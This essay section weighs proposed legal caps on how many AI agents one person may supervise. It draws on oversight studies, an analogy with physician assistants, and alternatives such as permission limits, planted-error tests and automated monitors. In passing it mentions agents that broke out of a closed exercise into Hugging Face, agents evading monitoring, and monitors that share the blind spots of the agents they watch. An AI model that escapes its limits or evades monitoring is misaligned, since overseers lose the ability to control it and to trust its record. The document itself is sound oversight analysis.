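### How well people catch agents' errors

A cap improves safety only if people with fewer agents catch more errors. Experiments so far show that people miss many errors even when supervising very few agents.

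In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once with an agent that uses a web browser. The tasks were to order a pizza, list the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical errors, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. The study had no group that ran one task at a time, so it can't show how much multitasking contributed to these errors.

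The researchers later tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A display like this could therefore persuade a company to give each person more agents without improving supervision.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people as they did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes passed the available checks despite a hidden defect. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when highly confident. Many had run generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. Each person oversaw only one agent, so even a cap of one would not have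 prevented these mistakes.

People may still notice things that agents miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person caught only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents introduced. But the agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical sense.

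None of these experiments compares how many errors people miss when they supervise three, six or twelve agents. Legislators would need that comparison to choose a cap. Research on nurses provides a roughly similar comparison for the number of patients per nurse.

The length of a session may matter as much as the number of agents. Approval fatigue builds up over a session, as it seems to have done in the test with dangerous commands. One busy agent can produce as many approval prompts as ten that rarely need approval, so a cap on agents would not necessarily reduce fatigue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend breaks and rotation between tasks, which address fatigue more directly than a cap would.

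The paper also argues that supervising agents erodes the skills it requires. Someone who no longer writes code gradually gets worse at spotting bad code, and people new to a field may never learn to spot it. A cap wouldn't prevent this, because someone who supervises only five agents all day still isn't doing the work. The paper suggests having supervisors regularly do the task without AI. Its evidence comes largely from other kinds of automation and from people's own reports, so it is uncertain how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills.

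One objection to the paper is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper answers that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The first point is stronger because a person can ignore a bad search result but may not be able to undo a payment.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Passi worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent. The study argues that effective oversight consists of knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing what it does, being able to control it, and intervening in time. A cap could give a supervisor more time to watch and intervene, but it wouldn't help someone who doesn't understand the work or has no authority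 to stop it. Passi and Singh also warn that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent when failures are rare.

### How agents differ from licensed professionals

A cap on how many physician assistants (PAs) a physician may supervise rests on the assumption that the PA is already a safeguard and the physician is a second check. PAs have years of training, can lose their licenses, and can refuse an unsafe instruction or call the physician. An AI agent may also stop and ask for help, but no licensing board can discipline it, so penalties can only influence the people and companies that build or use it.

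The supervisor may then be the only person anyone can blame. Passi and Singh describe such people as "moral crumple zones", who absorb responsibility for failures that others caused. The case for capping PAs is strongest where an employer sets the number and the physician bears the liability. An employee whose manager assigns them thirty agents could be in the same position. The accountability argument therefore applies to agents better than the evidence on patient safety does.

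Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose each of ten PAs has a 5% chance of misunderstanding a new rule, independently of the others. There is a 91% chance that at most one gets it wrong. If ten agents with the same 5% error rate run on one model with the same instructions and always fail together, there is a 95% chance that none gets it wrong and a 5% chance that all ten do. The average number of failures is the same, but the agents' supervisor occasionally has ten to deal with at once.

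Agents that fail in the same way can be easier to supervise, because finding a mistake in one agent's work reveals it in the others. But a cap can spread the errors across many supervisors. Suppose a company has 200 supervisors with five agents each, and each group of five handles 100 tasks a day. If one task in 500 goes wrong for the same reason, the company has 40 such errors a day, but each supervisor sees one about once a working week, if at all, and may think it was a fluke. Someone who read all the supervisors' reports together would notice the pattern much sooner than any one supervisor.

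Agents also work faster than people can review. Kansas gives physicians seven days to review the record of each patient a new PA sees. An agent that took four irreversible actions an hour would take 672 of them in that time. Review after the fact can find mistakes, but it comes too late to prevent the most serious ones.

A company can satisfy a cap by merging several agents into one, which a hospital can't do with patients. But agents are easier to inspect than people, because software can record everything they do. A board investigating a physician often has to rely on notes the physician wrote, while an inspector could compare an agent's actions with the supervisor's decisions minute by minute. Those records still wouldn't show whether the supervisor understood what was on the screen.

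### Arguments for and against a cap

Supporters of a cap can argue that it would protect supervisors from pressure to take on too many agents. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani observes that starting an agent takes only a keystroke or a sentence, but someone still has to check its work and reconcile it with other agents' changes. An employer sees the extra output immediately but may not see the missed errors for months. An employee who feels overloaded can't easily refuse a tenth agent, but could if the law set a limit of nine.

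A number is also easier to enforce than a general duty. Courts could take years to decide what "necessary support" means in Article 26, whereas a limit of nine is clear as soon as the law defines an agent. Defining an agent is difficult, because orchestrators and sub-agents make the count arbitrary. A limit on standard review minutes would protect the supervisor's time and leave less room for evasion, but it would be harder to explain and set.

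Opponents can reply that a cap would create false assurance. A company with eight agents per person could present that ratio as proof of effective oversight even if nobody read the agents' work, and the experiments suggest the supervisors might also believe the oversight was effective. A legislature could make the cap a minimum requirement alongside other duties, as California does with its nurse ratios. But regulators may focus on the violations that are easiest to prove. The Texas Medical Board, for example, imposed the same penalty for an unfiled agreement as for lending a name to a chain of medical spas.

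A single cap would also apply equally to systems that need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. Someone who can do 100 reviews a day could therefore cover about 255 tasks a day from the first system and 338 from the second.

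The right number would also change quickly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, so more than six years will have passed before its duties for high-risk systems begin. Legislators picking a number in 2021 would have had no experience with today's agents. A regulator could revise the limit more often than a legislature, but it would need new measurements each time. Texas still has a special rule for small-stock pharmacies that a later change made almost pointless.

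A low cap could also prevent useful work, though the loss may be smaller than it seems. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026) reports research from NTT Research and Harvard in which groups of agents performed best within a certain size range. In larger groups, agents could split into camps instead of agreeing. But that range depends on the task and is unrelated to how many agents a person can supervise. A hundred agents that can only search public documents may need less oversight than one agent with access to a bank account.

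Finally, companies could meet a cap by hiring people who supervise in name only. A company with 1,000 agents and a limit of ten per supervisor could hire 100 people at low wages to approve everything without reviewing it. Requiring supervisors to be competent would help, but the physicians who signed supervision agreements and stayed away were also qualified.

These objections are strong against a single limit for all agents. They are weaker against a limit for one kind of job in which the agents do similar work, the employer decides how many agents each supervisor oversees, and the supervisor answers for mistakes. For insurance claims, for instance, a regulator could measure how many errors supervisors miss at different workloads and base the limit on the results. It would have to repeat the test whenever the agents changed substantially.

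### Alternatives to counting agents

Each of the other rules that a legislature could adopt has its own weakness, so Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend using several measures together.

| Rule | What an inspector would check | How a company could comply without real oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Required personal tasks | Records of each task | Do the tasks hastily or record ones that nobody did |
| Minimum review time | How long each item was open | Leave items open unread |
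| Planted errors | The share that supervisors catch | Plant errors that are easy to find |
| Limits on permissions | Each agent's settings | Grant more access than the job needs |
| More agents after a good record | Error rates | Look less hard for errors |
| Automated monitoring | Alerts and the responses to them | Set the monitor to raise few alerts |

A law on AI agents could list tasks that supervisors must perform, as Medicare does for anesthesiologists. A supervisor might have to approve the plan before the agent starts, personally decide on every irreversible action, and check a random sample of finished work against the full record rather than the agent's own summary. The law should also specify who may do these tasks, because someone who benefits from an agent's output has a reason to approve it. The most serious decisions could therefore go to a second person.

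A minimum review time would stop supervisors from approving a complex request in two seconds. But the programmers who missed hidden defects had spent time on checks that could not find them. Review time is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether the review works.

A company can test a supervisor by planting known errors in agents' work and counting how many the supervisor catches. If passing requires catching at least 15 of 20, someone who catches 90% of errors on average has a 99% chance of passing, and someone who catches half has a 2% chance. At one planted error per working day, the test takes about a month. The company has to block each planted error before it can do harm, and the errors must be as subtle as real ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi caution that employers could use this kind of monitoring to judge workers' performance, which would give supervisors a reason to look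 for planted errors and neglect others.

**Limits on permissions** work even when nobody is paying attention. If each of twenty agents can spend at most $100 a day, together they can't spend more than $2,000 a day, however poor the supervision. Such limits are especially important because, as *Regulating AI Agents* notes, there may be no safe state to return to if an agent is stopped after an irreversible action. But the limits only work if agents can't get around them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be in a closed exercise.

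A supervisor could take on more agents once the current ones had a good record, much as medical residents earn independence. Agents can build a record quickly. Ten agents that each do 100 tasks a day would complete 3,000 tasks in three days. If they made no serious errors, their true rate of serious errors would probably be below one in 1,000 (with 95% confidence).

That calculation assumes that supervisors find every error. If they catch only 12%, as in two of the X-ray experiments, the same clean record is compatible with a serious error in about one task in 120. A clean record on one kind of work may also be a poor guide to other kinds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that agents do well in software engineering partly because programs can test the results, and that they do worse in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the results. An update to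 the model could make the old record irrelevant, so the supervisor might have to go back to overseeing fewer agents until the new version had been tested.

**Automated monitoring.** Software can check every action and send only suspicious ones to a person. An automatic classifier did far better than people in the test with dangerous commands. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and a monitor catches nine of those but also flags 1% of the safe actions. The supervisor gets about 109 alerts. At three minutes each, reviewing the alerts takes about five and a half hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000 actions. The supervisor's workload then depends on the number of alerts, however many agents produce them.

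About 100 of those 109 alerts would be false, so the supervisor could still start dismissing them without looking. If the monitor and the agents use the same model, the monitor may also miss the same errors the agents do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists agents evading monitoring as a possible failure. Davenport doubts that agents can be trusted to watch each other and wants people to do it, but people can't check all 10,000 actions a day. A company could reduce the risk by using a monitor from a different developer and testing it with planted errors, as it would test its supervisors.
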